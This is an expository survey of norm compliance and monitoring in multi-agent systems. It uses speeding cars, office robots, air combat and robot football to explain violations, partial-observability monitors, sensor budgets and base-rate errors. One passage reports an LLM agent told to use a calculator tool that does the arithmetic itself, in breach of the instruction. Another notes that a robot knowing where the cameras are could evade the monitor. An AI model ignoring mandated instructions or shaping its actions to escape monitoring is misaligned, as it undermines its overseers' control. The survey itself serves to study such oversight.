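# Detecting and reasoning about non-compliant agents in multi-agent systems

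## What it means for an agent not to comply

A multi-agent system is an environment in which several agents act and affect one another. An agent is a program or robot that perceives its surroundings and chooses its own actions, such as a driverless car, a warehouse robot or a trading program in an electronic market. The field is part of artificial intelligence, but the idea also applies outside it. *Monitoring norms* (Dastani, Torroni and Yorke-Smith, 2018), a survey that also covers law, economics and psychology, treats the firms in a supply chain as agents.

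Agents that choose their own actions get in each other's way, so the people who design multi-agent systems give them norms. A norm is a rule that states what an agent must, must not or may do in given conditions, and that the agent is able to break, unlike a physical limit. For example, a speed limit of 100 km/h is a norm for a car that can reach 180 km/h, but not for one that can only reach 90, because that car is unable to break it.

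### The form of a norm

Researchers usually write a norm as a conditional rule: IF some condition holds, THEN some behaviour is an obligation, a prohibition or a permission. Three examples for the highway:

- IF a car is on the highway, THEN PROHIBITION: speed above 100 km/h.
- IF an ambulance approaches from behind, THEN OBLIGATION: clear the lane within ten seconds.
- IF a car carries an emergency patient, THEN PERMISSION: speed above 100 km/h.

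A norm applies to an agent when the agent's situation meets the norm's condition. *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* (Criado and Such, 2015) gives an example in which three robots serve six offices, and a norm prohibits a robot from entering an office that another robot is already in. The robots start in offices a, d and e, so the general norm produces three concrete prohibitions, one for each of those offices. These prohibitions change when the robots move. Similarly, the speed limit produces a concrete prohibition for each car that comes up the ramp, and that prohibition lapses when the car leaves.

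Deciding whether a norm's condition is true can itself require a rule. For example, a car doing 110 on an exit ramp violates the highway speed limit only if the ramp counts as highway. Legal theorists call the rules that settle such questions constitutive norms, and they have the form "in context C, A counts as B".

An agent violates a prohibition if it does the forbidden thing while the norm applies. A car that drives at 120 for ten seconds has broken the speed limit, even if it slows down afterwards. Judging an obligation also requires a time limit. If a car has ten seconds to clear the lane after an ambulance appears, it has violated nothing by still being there after three. Many formal definitions therefore include more than a condition and a behaviour. In *Reasoning about Norms Revision* (2018), a norm consists of a condition, an obligation or prohibition, a deadline, and a sanction,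 which is a cost that follows a violation. *Linking sanctions to norms in practice* (2022) also gives each norm an activation and a deactivation, and a prohibition holds between the two. Criado and Such set no time limit and treat an obligation as violated as soon as the agent does something else. This suits robots that make one move per step but would work badly for the ambulance rule.

Criado and Such treat everything as permitted by default, so their norms are only obligations and prohibitions. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022), which concerns agents that learn by trial and error, shortens the list further by treating a prohibition as an obligation not to act: F(p | q) ≡ O(¬p | q), where q is the condition and p the behaviour. A permission is still useful when it overrides a prohibition that would otherwise hold, as the rule about emergency patients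 does.

### Four cars at 120

Suppose a roadside camera records four cars breaking the speed limit, all at 120. The first driver's speedometer is broken and shows 95. The second driver never saw the sign. The third knows the limit but is in a hurry, and the fourth knows it but is carrying an emergency patient. In ordinary speech, people might call any of these cars deviant, faulty or disobedient without distinguishing between the terms.

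Whether a car is *unusual* depends on the other traffic. If most of the traffic flows at 120, our four cars are ordinary and the car doing 100 stands out. Anomaly detection, a method from computer security, models normal behaviour and treats deviations from it as a problem, so on that highway it would flag the only car keeping to the limit. Dastani and colleagues borrow a distinction from the social sciences between descriptive norms, which concern what people do, and injunctive norms, which concern what they should do. Here, "norm" means only the injunctive kind.

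A *violation* is behaviour that does not conform to a norm that applies to it. A speed limit, for example, applies regardless of what the driver knew or wanted, so a driver who unknowingly exceeds it still violates it, though their ignorance may well change the response.

A *technical fault* is a condition of the machine, and it can exist without any violation. A speedometer that shows 100 at a true speed of 80 is as faulty as the one that shows 95 at 120, but it only makes the car go slower.

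*Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026) defines disobedience as an intentional norm violation. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025), drawing on earlier work, also requires that the agent understand the instruction it departs from. For a program, intention can simply mean that it has the speed limit stored, has a correct reading of its own speed, and selects 120 anyway.

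| Car at 120 | Violation | Technical fault | Disobedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken speedometer | yes | yes | no |
| Never saw the sign | yes | depends on why | no |
| In a hurry | yes | no | yes |
| Emergency patient | yes, unless a permission covers it | no | yes, if it is a violation |

The rows for the car that missed the sign and the car with the broken speedometer need some defence. The first car has a fault if mud covered its camera, but not if a branch covered the sign. If a branch was the cause, repairing the car won't help, and the next car will probably make the same mistake. Slavkovik and colleagues read unintentional violations as a symptom of poor transparency about which norms hold and for whom. This fits the case of the branch well but hardly applies to the mud. Their account of unintentional violation is also a little narrow for the second car, because it describes an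 agent that did not know of the norm, whereas this car knows the norm and is wrong about its own speed. The excuses they list elsewhere, based on lack of knowledge and lack of ability, cover this car better.

The emergency car is a harder case because the answer depends on how the rules are written. If they explicitly permit speeding with an emergency patient, that permission overrides the speed limit and there is no violation. If they don't, the car has broken the limit on purpose, which is disobedience by definition, even if it was right to hurry. Slavkovik and colleagues use nearly the same example, a driverless taxi that speeds through a 50 km/h zone with a passenger in a medical emergency. They choose to record the breach and waive the sanction rather than say that no breach took place. That seems better when nobody can list the exceptions in advance, since the record at least shows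 how often they come up. "Disobedience" then doesn't imply blame by itself, and the paper distinguishes several types, only some of which call for punishment.

An agent sometimes has to violate a norm to comply with an order. If the passenger of the hurried car told it to do 120, the car could have kept to the speed limit only by refusing. Non-compliance covers any departure from a norm, an order or an agreed protocol, intended or not. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues, 2026) studies deliberate refusals of orders and sets malfunctions aside. Yet its examples of deliberate non-compliance include a household robot that does not fetch a sandwich because its battery is empty, though the paper later acknowledges that such a machine has no real choice. It is simpler to call this non-compliance through inability and to keep "refusal" for agents that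 could have done the task. Some researchers build agents to refuse in this second sense, and call them rebel agents.

*Willful Disobedience* (2026) examines the recorded steps of agents built on large language models. In one example, an agent is instructed to use a calculator tool but does the arithmetic in its own text instead. The paper suggests that the agent may in effect be treating the tool as unnecessary and saving time, and that a correct answer can make this look like a feature. But if the instruction was mandatory, the agent violated it even if the answer was correct. The paper leaves open where to draw the line between binding commands and advice, and suggests that developers write policies that distinguish the two. The missing tool call alone does not show that the violation was "willful", in the sense that the agent considered the rule and decided not to follow it.

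### Making violations impossible, or responding to them

A system can get its agents to keep a norm by regimentation or by enforcement. Regimentation means building the environment so that a violation cannot happen, for example by fitting every car with a governor that cuts the engine at a speed of 100. Enforcement leaves the violation possible and responds after somebody detects it, as when a camera catches a speeding driver, who is then fined. *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (2024) distinguishes enforcement by a central authority, by some of the agents acting as police, and by each agent on itself.

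Regimentation is appealing because a system without violations needs no cameras, but it takes away some of the agents' freedom to choose, which was the reason for using agents. *Governing Governance* (2017) raises the problem of a driver who has to exceed the limit in an emergency. A governor would hold our fourth car to the limit along with the third. One could program exceptions for emergencies and for drivers escaping a rockfall, but Slavkovik and colleagues, in their paper on disobedience, doubt that anyone can write constraints to fit every situation outside small, controlled environments. Regimentation also fails when its own parts fail. For example, a governor that takes its readings from the broken speedometer will let the car do 120.

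All of this assumes that whoever runs the road can install governors. That assumption fails in an open system, whose members come from different makers and may join or leave. Dastani and colleagues point out that the internal design of agents in such a system may be unknown, so nobody can intervene in the procedures that produce their behaviour. The road authority, which did not write the cars' software, can demand a governor, but that demand is another norm that a manufacturer can break. Manufacturers do not always want to comply. *Norm Deviation in Multiagent Systems* (2023) cites an "assertive" driving mode that Tesla announced, in which a car could roll slowly through a stop where traffic law generally requires a full halt.

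The authority can regiment only the part of the system it owns. It can put a barrier on the ramp and keep it closed to cars without a valid registration, much as an electronic market can reject a badly formed bid. Once cars pass the barrier, the authority has to watch what they do and respond. This requires a monitor, a component or agent that decides from observations whether a norm was kept or broken. The monitor needs access only to the car's outward behaviour, not its software, so it can be used where regimentation can't.

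### Learning from earlier cases

A speed reading and a norm are enough to establish a violation, but they give little information about its cause. A road authority could infer the cause from general rules (for example, that hazard lights mean an emergency) or from what similar incidents turned out to be. The second approach is case-based reasoning, which solves a new problem by retrieving similar past problems and adapting their solutions. *Case-Based Reasoning* (Aamodt and Plaza, 1994) gives the standard description of the method as a cycle of four steps: retrieve, reuse, revise and retain. The paper gives the example of a physician who is reminded of a patient from two weeks earlier by a similarity in important symptoms, not in hair colour.

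Suppose the camera records a car travelling at 120 with its hazard lights on, heading for the hospital exit. The authority has two cases on file. In case A, a car was travelling at 130 towards the hospital with its hazard lights on. It turned out to be carrying a patient, and the authority waived the fine. In case B, a car was travelling at 120 towards another exit without hazard lights. The driver was merely late and paid the fine.

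The system retrieves cases using a measure of similarity. A common measure scores how closely each feature matches, from 0 to 1, multiplies each score by a weight for the feature's importance, and adds up the results. Suppose speed has a weight of 0.2, and the lights and the exit have weights of 0.4 each. Case A, whose speed is close but not equal, scores 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 1 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.98. Case B matches only on speed and scores 0.20, so the system retrieves case A.

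The reuse step applies the old solution to the new problem, proposing that this car was also carrying a patient and that the fine should be waived. The revise step tests that proposal. The authority asks the hospital, which admitted nobody at that hour, and the car's log shows that it was late to collect a passenger from the hospital car park. The explanation was therefore wrong, and the fine stands. The retain step stores the corrected case and the reason for the mistake. In later cases, the system can use this example, in which the lights and exit wrongly suggested an emergency, as a reason to check admissions early.

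The scores depend heavily on the weights, which somebody chose. With 0.9 on speed and 0.05 on each of the other features, A would score 0.91 and B would score 0.90, practically a tie. High similarity is a reason to try an old answer first, but it isn't evidence that the answer is right, so the cycle includes a revision step.

The method is old but still in use. *Review of Case-Based Reasoning for LLM Agents* (Hatalis, Christou and Kondapalli, 2025) applies the same four steps to agents built on language models. It defines a stored case as a problem, a solution, an outcome and background data such as time and origin. *Towards Persistent Case-Based Memory for Autonomous Data Science* (2026) uses the cycle to give such an agent a memory that lasts from one task to the next.

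The highway authority therefore has three questions to answer about any car travelling at 120. The first is whether the car broke a norm that applied to it at that moment. The second is why it was travelling at that speed, whether because of a fault, ignorance, haste or a good reason. The third is how to respond, whether with a repair, a clearer sign, a fine, a waiver or a different speed limit. An error in an early answer carries over into the later ones, and even the first question is hard to answer correctly when the camera covers only a few hundred metres of road.

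## Detecting a violation when the monitor sees only part of what happens

Checking the speed limit would be simple if cameras covered the whole highway. A rule-based monitor processes events in the order they happen. For each event, it records what happened, works out which norms now apply to which agents, compares the agents' behaviour with those norms, and reports any violation.

*Norm Approximation for Imperfect Monitors* (Alechina, Dastani and Logan, 2014) spells out the comparison for norms that have a condition, a required or forbidden behaviour, and a deadline. For each norm, the monitor sets a flag when the condition becomes true and keeps it set even if the condition later lapses. Under the ambulance rule, the monitor sets the flag when the ambulance appears and removes it if the car clears the lane in time. If ten seconds pass first, the monitor reports a violation. An agent violates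 a prohibition if it shows the forbidden behaviour before the deadline, and complies if the deadline comes first.

The wording of a norm affects how early the monitor can report a violation. Alechina and colleagues use the example of a road with a 60 mph limit between positions 1 and 3. If the norm forbids going faster than 60 at position 2, a car doing 70 there violates it immediately. If the norm instead obliges the car to do 60 at position 2 before it reaches position 3, the same car violates it only at position 3, because an obligation isn't violated until its deadline. An authority that wants to stop a car while it is speeding should therefore write a prohibition.

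All this requires the monitor to determine at every moment whether the condition, the behaviour and the deadline hold, which real monitors often can't do. Criado and Such point out that speed radars are expensive, so traffic authorities install only a few at critical places. Other violations happen where the monitor can't observe them at all. For example, the police may never see a black-market sale, only the money laundering that follows it.

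One observation can prove that an agent broke a prohibition, but a monitor with gaps in its record may be unable to prove that the agent respected it. For example, one camera reading above the speed limit proves that a car broke the limit, but readings below the limit don't prove that the car kept to it between cameras. With obligations, one observation can prove compliance, but the lack of one doesn't prove a violation. Criado and Such therefore allow a third verdict, "unknown". Their monitor reports a broken obligation or a respected prohibition only when it has recorded an action for every agent at that step.

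### Working out the moves nobody saw

A monitor can deduce some of the events it misses. Suppose two cameras stand 10 km apart on the highway and read number plates but not speeds. A car passes one at 12:00 and the other at 12:05. It averaged 120 km/h, so it must have exceeded 100 km/h somewhere in between.

Criado and Such turn this kind of reasoning into a general method. The monitor has a description of every action the agents can take, including what must be true before the action and what becomes true after it. When the monitor observes an action, it can therefore infer facts about the situation before and after. A robot that leaves office a must have been in office a, even if nobody saw it arrive. The monitor then looks for unseen actions that could have led from one set of established facts to the next.

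In the office example, robots 1, 2 and 3 start in offices a, d and e respectively. Every robot moves at every step, and none may enter an office that is occupied when the move begins. Cameras cover only the corridors between a and b, b and c, and b and f. At the first step, a camera records robot 1 going from a to b, while robots 2 and 3 move out of sight. At the next step, a camera records robot 3 going from a to b.

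Robot 3 began in e, where corridors lead to a, d and f. One step later it was in a, so the move the monitor missed must have been from e to a. Robot 1 was in a when that move began, so robot 3 broke the norm. Robot 2 began in d and could have gone to a or e. The monitor has no later sighting of robot 2, but either move would have broken the norm, because robot 1 was in a and robot 3 was in e. Without this reasoning, the monitor would have reported neither robot.

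Criado and Such call robot 3's violation "identified" because the monitor has worked out the exact move. They call robot 2's violation "discovered" because the monitor has established that a violation occurred but not which move it was. If the system must record a specific offence for robot 2, they suggest a presumption of innocence, under which the monitor assumes the least serious possible offence. A discovered violation is still enough to justify watching an agent more closely.

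Detecting a violation isn't enough to justify blame. Robot 2 had to move, and both of its possible moves were forbidden, so it couldn't have complied. Criado and Such note that these cases can expose a badly designed norm. They can also arise when an agent has left itself no way to comply, like a driver who starts to overtake and then can't finish without speeding.

Criado and Such offer two ways to search for the missing moves. Full reconstruction lists every combination of unseen moves that fits the known facts and accepts only the moves that appear in all of them. In the example, both possible combinations contain robot 3's move from e to a. The number of combinations soon becomes unmanageable, so the approximate method lists each agent's possible moves separately. If an agent's list has one entry, that move happened. If it has several and all are forbidden, the agent committed a violation.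 The computation grows roughly with the square of the number of agents, but the method can miss conclusions that depend on how several agents' actions fit together.

A simulation tested this in buildings with 3 to 500 offices and 2 to 250 robots. Corridors and cameras were placed at random, and each robot chose its moves at random. The simulation ran 100 times, for 100 steps each time. The table gives the share of all violations that a monitor detected from observed moves alone, and the share it detected with approximate reconstruction.

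| Corridors with a camera | Observed moves only | Reconstruction: exact move identified | Reconstruction: violation discovered, move unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11% | 14% | 9% |
| 40% | 31% | 40% | 12% |
| 60% | 55% | 71% | 10% |
| 80% | 78% | 91% | 4% |

Full reconstruction was feasible only in buildings with at most ten offices and five robots. In those buildings, with cameras in 40% of the corridors, it found 68% of violations, compared with 32% from observed moves alone. The approximate method identified 67% and discovered another 5%, so it did no worse than full reconstruction. It did do worse in a separate set of 1,000 random simulations with several norms and with actions that depended on one another. With up to five agents and a 40% chance of observing each action, observation alone caught 32% of violations, the approximate method 45% and full reconstruction 56%.

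These gains are much larger when the agents have few options. When a building had only as many corridors as offices, so that robots had little choice of route, the approximate method identified 98% of violations, compared with 51% from observation alone. When the building had a fifth of the additional corridors it could hold, the method identified 55% and discovered another 6%, compared with 48% from observation alone. A highway is closer to the second building, since a driver can do many things between two cameras. The simulations also didn't test robots that try to avoid detection, because the robots moved at random. A robot that knew where the cameras were could choose its moves so that there was always a lawful explanation for what they recorded.

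### When two states look the same

Deduction doesn't help much if the camera is too coarse. Alechina and colleagues return to their example of a road with a 60 mph limit, where cars now travel at 60, 70 or 80 mph and the camera can detect only whether a car is going faster than 70. It registers a violation at 80, but it gives the same reading at 60 and 70, so the monitor can't decide whether a car at either of those speeds broke the norm.

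They propose replacing the norm with one that the camera can always check. The new norm must never count a lawful act as a violation and, subject to that, should miss as few real violations as possible. Here the new norm bans exceeding 70. The monitor catches the car at 80 and misses the one at 70, but it never wrongly flags the car at 60.

The same approach works for each part of a norm. For a prohibition, the designer narrows the condition and the forbidden behaviour to cases the monitor can be certain of, and widens the deadline to every case that might count as the deadline, so that the norm lapses early if the monitor is unsure whether the deadline has arrived. For an obligation, the designer narrows the condition and the deadline but widens the required behaviour, so that 60 and 70 both count as keeping to 60. Alechina and colleagues prove that no other norm decidable from the same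 observations catches more violations without making some false accusations. Computing the norm can take exponential time, and they show that the problem is inherently hard, so a better algorithm is unlikely to help much.

The highway authority can use this to compare equipment. With a few accurate cameras, it can enforce the 100 km/h limit only near a camera, while many cheap cameras that register only speeds above 110 let it enforce a limit of 110 everywhere. The cheap cameras catch all four of the cars at 120 wherever they are, but never catch a car at 105.

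Alechina and colleagues argue that agents need to know which norms are really in force to decide rationally whether to comply. That is reasonable, but drivers who learn that the authority acts only above 110 will probably treat 110 as the limit. Criado and Such object that an electronic marketplace can't rewrite trading law to match what its sensors can detect. This objection seems less serious, because the operator can leave the law unchanged and use the weaker norm only to decide when to impose a sanction.

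### When watching everything costs too much

Designers can often choose which monitoring equipment to use. In *Resource-Bounded Norm Monitoring in Multi-agent Systems*, Criado (2018) studies which sensors to buy on a fixed budget. Her example is a smart home with three norms: nobody may raise the thermostat, nobody may lower it, and nobody may open the window while the air conditioner is on. A climate controller that logs all use of the thermostat and air conditioner costs 5, a window sensor costs 1, and the budget is 5.

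Suppose the owner buys the cheap window sensor. Somebody then commits two violations by turning on the air conditioner, raising the thermostat and opening the window. The sensor registers the window opening, but the monitor can't detect that the air conditioner is on, so it reports nothing. With the climate controller, it would have detected the thermostat violation but not the window violation.

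Criado scores a set of sensors by how much of each norm it reveals. A norm has up to three kinds of element: the action it regulates, the conditions that activate it and the conditions that end it. The climate controller reveals every element of the two thermostat norms and two of the three elements of the window norm, so it scores 1 + 1 + 2/3 = 8/3. The window sensor scores only 1/3. The measure slightly overstates the controller's usefulness, since it adds 2/3 for a norm whose violations the controller can never reveal.

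Finding the best set of sensors takes too long when there are many to choose from. Criado's monitor therefore builds two sets and keeps the better one. It builds the first by repeatedly adding the sensor with the highest value, and the second by repeatedly adding the sensor with the highest ratio of value to cost. Because each sensor adds less when others are already in place, this procedure is guaranteed to reach at least ½(1 − 1/e), or about 32%, of the best possible score, and it usually does much better in practice.

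Criado ran random simulations with 100 agents and 10 to 50 sensors. With a budget of 20% of the price of all the sensors, the monitor could check 30% of the norms reliably and another 14% some of the time. With 60%, it could check 67% reliably and another 18% some of the time. It detected 7–16% more violations and fulfilments than a monitor that bought as many cheap sensors as it could. In simulations small enough to try every set of sensors, it detected 89% of what the best set did.

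She also compared it with a monitor that predicts the agents' next actions and switches sensors at every step. In the random simulations, the switching monitor detected 1–4% more violations, which was not a statistically significant difference, and the fixed set of sensors needed 71–94% less computing time. On standard planning problems, such as stacking blocks and routing deliveries, the fixed set detected 17–114% more violations. This was partly because the agents there could do almost anything next, which made prediction hard, and partly because switching makes omissions difficult to prove. For example, to show that a car failed to clear the lane for an ambulance, a camera has to watch it for the full ten seconds.

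### Cars that judge their neighbours

If a road has no central monitor, the vehicles have to watch one another. In *Decentralized Intrusion Detection For Secure Cooperative Multi–Agent Systems*, Fagiolini, Valenti and colleagues design a monitor for this case and test it on a simulated two-lane automated highway. The same rules apply to every vehicle. A vehicle that comes up behind another must move to the left lane if there is room and slow down otherwise. It must return to the right lane as soon as that lane is free.

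Correct behaviour depends on vehicles the observer may not be able to see. A car that moves left on an apparently empty road might be breaking the rules, or it might be overtaking a vehicle that it hides from the observer behind it. The observer first assumes the smallest number of hidden vehicles consistent with its view and predicts what the rules allow the car to do. If the car does something else, the observer assumes one more hidden vehicle and predicts again. It declares the car faulty only when no number of vehicles that could physically fit in the hidden space explains the behaviour.

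In the simulation, the observed car first drives fast in the right lane, which the rules allow even if no vehicle is hidden. It then moves left. The rules would forbid this if no vehicle were hidden, but a hidden slower vehicle ahead would justify it, so the observer still classifies the car as correct. The car then stays in the left lane at speed, although the observer can see that the right lane beside it is free. The rules now require it to move right whether or not another vehicle is hidden, so the observer classifies it as faulty, without distinguishing a breakdown from tampering.

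This one simulated case shows how the method works but doesn't measure how often it errs. The method also makes it easy for violators to avoid detection. For example, a car that moves left for no reason goes undetected whenever the observer can't see the road ahead of it.

A second observer may be able to see what the first cannot. If a car further up the road reports that the hidden space is empty, no lawful explanation remains for the move to the left. *Consensus–based Distributed Intrusion Detection for Multi–Robot Systems* (Fagiolini, Pellinacci and colleagues, 2008) has robots exchange what they have seen until they agree on a neighbour's behaviour, and gives conditions under which they reach agreement and an upper limit on how long it takes. Earlier observations can help too. A car that passed the spot two seconds earlier may have seen what is now out of view, and *Dynamic Distributed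 Intrusion Detection for Secure Multi–Robot Systems* (Fagiolini, Babboni and Bicchi, 2009) extends the monitors to use such information.

How robots can pool their observations depends on what they exchange. Sensors measuring a temperature can repeatedly average their values with their neighbours' until all of them agree, but averaging makes no sense when one robot reports an empty lane and another reports that it can't tell. Fagiolini, Bicchi and Visibelli therefore developed a form of agreement on logical values. *Distributed Intrusion Detection for the Security of Industrial Cooperative Robot* (Fagiolini, Dini and Bicchi, 2014) combined a local monitor with agreement on sets of possibilities and tested the combination on simulated forklifts.

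A robot that breaks traffic rules may also send false reports about other robots. In *On the Robust Synthesis of Logical Consensus Algorithms*, Fagiolini and Bicchi (2013) design a procedure that lets robots still reach the right agreement if the number of failed or malicious robots stays below a fixed bound. The procedure works only if enough robots can see the relevant events and the network connects them well enough.

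### How much one alarm proves

The monitors of Criado and Such, of Alechina and colleagues, and of Criado may miss violations but are designed not to report false ones. Dastani and colleagues distinguish monitors that observe accurately but incompletely from monitors that make mistakes, and the guarantee against false reports covers only the first kind. Criado's proof, for example, assumes that observations are incomplete but correct. If a sensor fails without anyone noticing, her monitor can report that an agent neglected an obligation when the sensor missed the action. She suggests favouring reliable sensors, which makes such errors rarer but doesn't rule them out.

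Even a small error rate matters a lot when violations are rare. Suppose 1,000 cars use the highway and 2% of them exceed the limit. The monitor raises an alarm for 90% of the speeding cars and 5% of the rest.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Within the limit | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

Only 18 of the 67 alarms are correct, or about 27%. The probability that a car was speeding, given an alarm, is (0.02 × 0.90) / (0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.05) ≈ 0.27. False alarms outnumber correct ones because 980 of the cars are within the limit and only 20 are speeding. An alarm still raises the probability of speeding from 2% to 27%, but an authority that fined every flagged driver would mostly fine people who had kept to the limit. Those fines would also weaken deterrence, because keeping to the limit would no longer protect a driver from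 punishment.

Catching more violators barely increases the share of alarms that are correct. If the monitor caught all 20, that share would rise only to 29%, whereas cutting the false alarm rate from 5% to 1% would raise it to about 65%. The share also depends on location. On a stretch where 20% of drivers speed, 82% of the original monitor's alarms would be correct. The same arithmetic applies to systems that recognise deviation without explicit rules.

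Whether 27% is enough depends on what the authority does next. If it can only fine a driver or do nothing, fining on a single alarm makes sense only if letting a violator go is at least 49/18, or about 2.7, times as bad as fining an innocent driver. Few authorities would accept that weighting for a speeding fine, and fewer still for a driving ban. A second check burdens an innocent driver much less than a fine. If it has the same error rates as the first and its errors are independent, about 16 violators and between two and three innocent drivers will fail both checks, so a driver who fails both was speeding with a probability of about 87%. However, roughly two more violators will escape. This calculation holds only if the errors are independent. A second reading from the same miscalibrated radar will probably repeat the mistake, so the authority should check the car's own log or a different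 camera.

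## Recognising deviation from past cases, plans and written descriptions

The monitors described so far compare behaviour with precisely written norms, but such norms are often unavailable. For example, no rulebook lists everything a hostile pilot might do, and a newcomer to a road may not know the unwritten rules that local drivers follow. Without precise norms, a monitor has to compare behaviour with something else, such as records of past behaviour, the plans that other agents choose and avoid, or examples and descriptions in ordinary language.

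Past behaviour and plans show only what agents do, so the monitor has to infer what they are allowed to do and can easily mistake a habit for a rule.

### Matching an aircraft's movements with past cases

Case-based behaviour recognition labels an agent's behaviour by finding similar behaviour in a store of past cases. *Case-Based Behavior Recognition to Facilitate Planning in Unmanned Air Vehicles*, by Borck, Karneeb and colleagues, describes a 2014 prototype for an uncrewed aircraft that accompanies a human pilot in simulated air combat. The opponents are too far away to see. The uncrewed aircraft receives an opponent's position only while its own radar or an ally's detects that opponent, and must infer the opponent's behaviour from these positions.

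In the worked example, an opponent follows one of two friendly aircraft for ten seconds and then turns away. The program divides the fifteen-second period into three steps. For each step, it records measures such as the share of friendly aircraft that the opponent has on its radar, is facing or is closing in on. These shares are 0.5 while the opponent is following one of the two aircraft. The program also keeps a memory of a few facts about the whole period, such as whether the opponent has shown aggressive tendencies.

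The program then compares this record with two stored cases, one of a passive aircraft and one of an "all out aggressive" aircraft that faced and closed in on both of its opponents. According to Borck and colleagues, the program picks the aggressive case because the first two steps and the remembered facts are similar.

Taken literally, however, their scoring rule picks the passive case instead. It adds up the differences between a past case and the new record, ignoring any feature that appears in only one of them. The passive case shares just one feature with the new record, that the aircraft still has weapons left, and they agree on it exactly, so the total difference is zero. The aggressive case differs by 0.5 on several features. A missing feature has to count as a difference, or the case with the least information will match almost anything.

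Borck, Karneeb and colleagues (2015), in *Case-Based Behavior Recognition in Beyond Visual Range Air Combat*, tested a fuller version. It has five features for the current moment, such as whether the aircraft is within an opponent's missile range, and five for memory, such as whether it has ever broken off an encounter. The similarity between a new record q and a stored case c falls as their features diverge:

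sim(q, c) = −α × (average weighted difference in current features) − β × (average weighted difference in memory features), where α + β = 1.

The program retrieves every case above a minimum similarity and gives the new record the label of the closest one. Its confidence is the share of retrieved cases with that label. If it retrieves nothing, or if the confidence is below 0.1, it returns "unknown". Borck and colleagues set this limit low so that the program would give an answer even at low confidence.

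The stored cases came from simulations in which the program received complete information and the true label of each aircraft's behaviour. Some labels were still misleading, because a "safety aggressive" aircraft, which attacks but protects itself, flies exactly like an all-out aggressive one until it turns to escape a missile. Borck and colleagues therefore removed most pairs of nearly identical cases with different labels. They also scored the program only on periods when an observer could have told the behaviours apart.

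The 30 trials had two aircraft on each side and four possible behaviours: all-out aggressive, safety aggressive, passive, and oblivious to the other team. The program gave the right label 55% of the time when it weighted current and memory features equally, and 50% of the time without memory. Random guessing would be right about 25% of the time. Accuracy began at the level of guessing and rose as the program saw more, but later became erratic. For example, when a cautious aircraft was trying to get away but was still within missile range, the program labelled it all-out aggressive.

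The label is meant to help the uncrewed aircraft predict what happens next. A combat simulator projects each aircraft's recognised behaviour forward, and the uncrewed aircraft can use the result to judge its own plan. It could also compare the projection with what the radar later shows and choose a new goal if the two differ. As of 2015, Borck and colleagues had planned this comparison but not completed it. With labels that are right 55% of the time, many such differences would come from wrong labels rather than changes in the opponent's behaviour. Even a correct label doesn't establish a violation, because somebody still has to decide which behaviours are forbidden.

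### Predicting the next move in robot football

A program can also use past cases to predict single actions. *I Know What You're Doing* (Gabel and Godehardt, 2015) does this in a simulated robot football league. Ten times a second, each player chooses a basic action, which is a dash, turn or kick with a chosen power or angle. Other researchers had called prediction at this level infeasible.

Their program watches an opponent dribble the ball. Each case records where the ball would be relative to the player, and how fast it would be moving, a tenth of a second later if the player did nothing. The program then observes what actually happens, uses the simulator's known physics to work out which action must have caused it, and stores that action as the case's solution. To predict the next action, it finds the three most similar cases, chooses "dash" or "kick" by majority vote, and averages the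 power and angle of the cases with the chosen action.

Gabel and Godehardt tested the program on players from five competition teams. The table shows how often it predicted the wrong type of action, and how often it would have been wrong if it had always predicted the more common type.

| Opponent's team | Always the more common action | 100 cases | About 1,500 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| WrightEagle | 18.7% | 13.0% | 9.0% |
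| Brainstormers | 38.5% | 28.3% | 14.5% |
| Helios | 20.1% | 17.0% | 13.1% |
| YuShan | 30.0% | 13.9% | 10.6% |
| FCPortugal | 22.0% | 12.4% | 8.3% |

Collecting 1,500 cases took 200 seconds of play. The program predicted between 65% and 83% of kicks, compared with 92% to 97% of dashes. When it correctly predicted a kick, its estimate of the angle was off by about 20 degrees on average.

The conditions were much easier than in air combat. The program observed a nearby player continuously and chose between only two answers. No defender disturbed the dribbler, and Gabel and Godehardt left out turns because an undisturbed dribbler seldom makes them. They expect a player under attack to turn more often and behave differently in general.

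The predictions were intended for training a defender, not for detecting deviation. At ten actions a second and an error rate of 8% to 15%, a monitor that used them for detection would make about one wrong prediction every second while the player did nothing unusual. It would have to wait for a long run of wrong predictions before flagging a change in the player's behaviour.

### Inferring norms from the plans agents avoid

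An observer who doesn't know the norms can try to infer them from what other agents never do. Suppose travellers from Aberdeen to Paris could change planes in London, but none ever does. One explanation is a norm against travelling through London. *Norm Identification through Plan Recognition* (Oren and Meneguzzi, 2020) turns this idea into an algorithm.

The observer needs a plan library, which lists the ways of achieving each goal in that environment. It watches an agent's actions and works out which goal and plan they belong to. It then lists every other plan that would have reached the same goal from the same starting point. If agents always comply, whatever the agent did can't be forbidden and may be obligatory. Anything it didn't do but would have done under another plan may be forbidden. After many observations, the observer keeps an obligation only if every agent with the relevant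 goal fulfilled it, and a prohibition only if no agent did the forbidden thing.

This works in a society where everyone complies. Oren and Meneguzzi contrast it with earlier methods that learn norms by watching agents receive sanctions, and so have little to learn from when violations are rare.

However, a single violation makes the method rule out a prohibition permanently. If one traveller changes planes in London, the method can no longer infer that doing so is prohibited. Oren and Meneguzzi therefore propose a second version. For each possible prohibition, it counts how often agents avoided an act that another plan would have included, and how often they did it. It accepts the prohibition if the ratio of the first count to the second is above a threshold.

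Suppose a service road offers drivers on the highway a short cut to the hospital exit. Of 200 drivers heading for that exit, 190 stay on the highway and 10 use the service road, so the ratio is 190/10 = 19. With a threshold of 5, the observer concludes that a norm forbids the short cut and that 10 drivers broke it. With a threshold of t, the observer can infer the norm as long as the share of violators is below 1/(1 + t), which is about 17% here. If 40 of the 200 drivers took the short cut, the ratio would be 4 and the observer would conclude that it was allowed. For the same reason, the observer would never discover a speed limit that most drivers ignore.

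The published algorithm needs a correction before it can do this. It counts each performance of an act as evidence that the act is obligatory, but never counts omissions as evidence against the obligation. The ten drivers on the service road therefore make the short cut look obligatory as well as forbidden. A final step deletes any obligation and prohibition that contradict each other, so these ten violations lead the algorithm to delete the prohibition. Counting the 190 drivers who stayed on the highway as evidence against the obligation fixes this.

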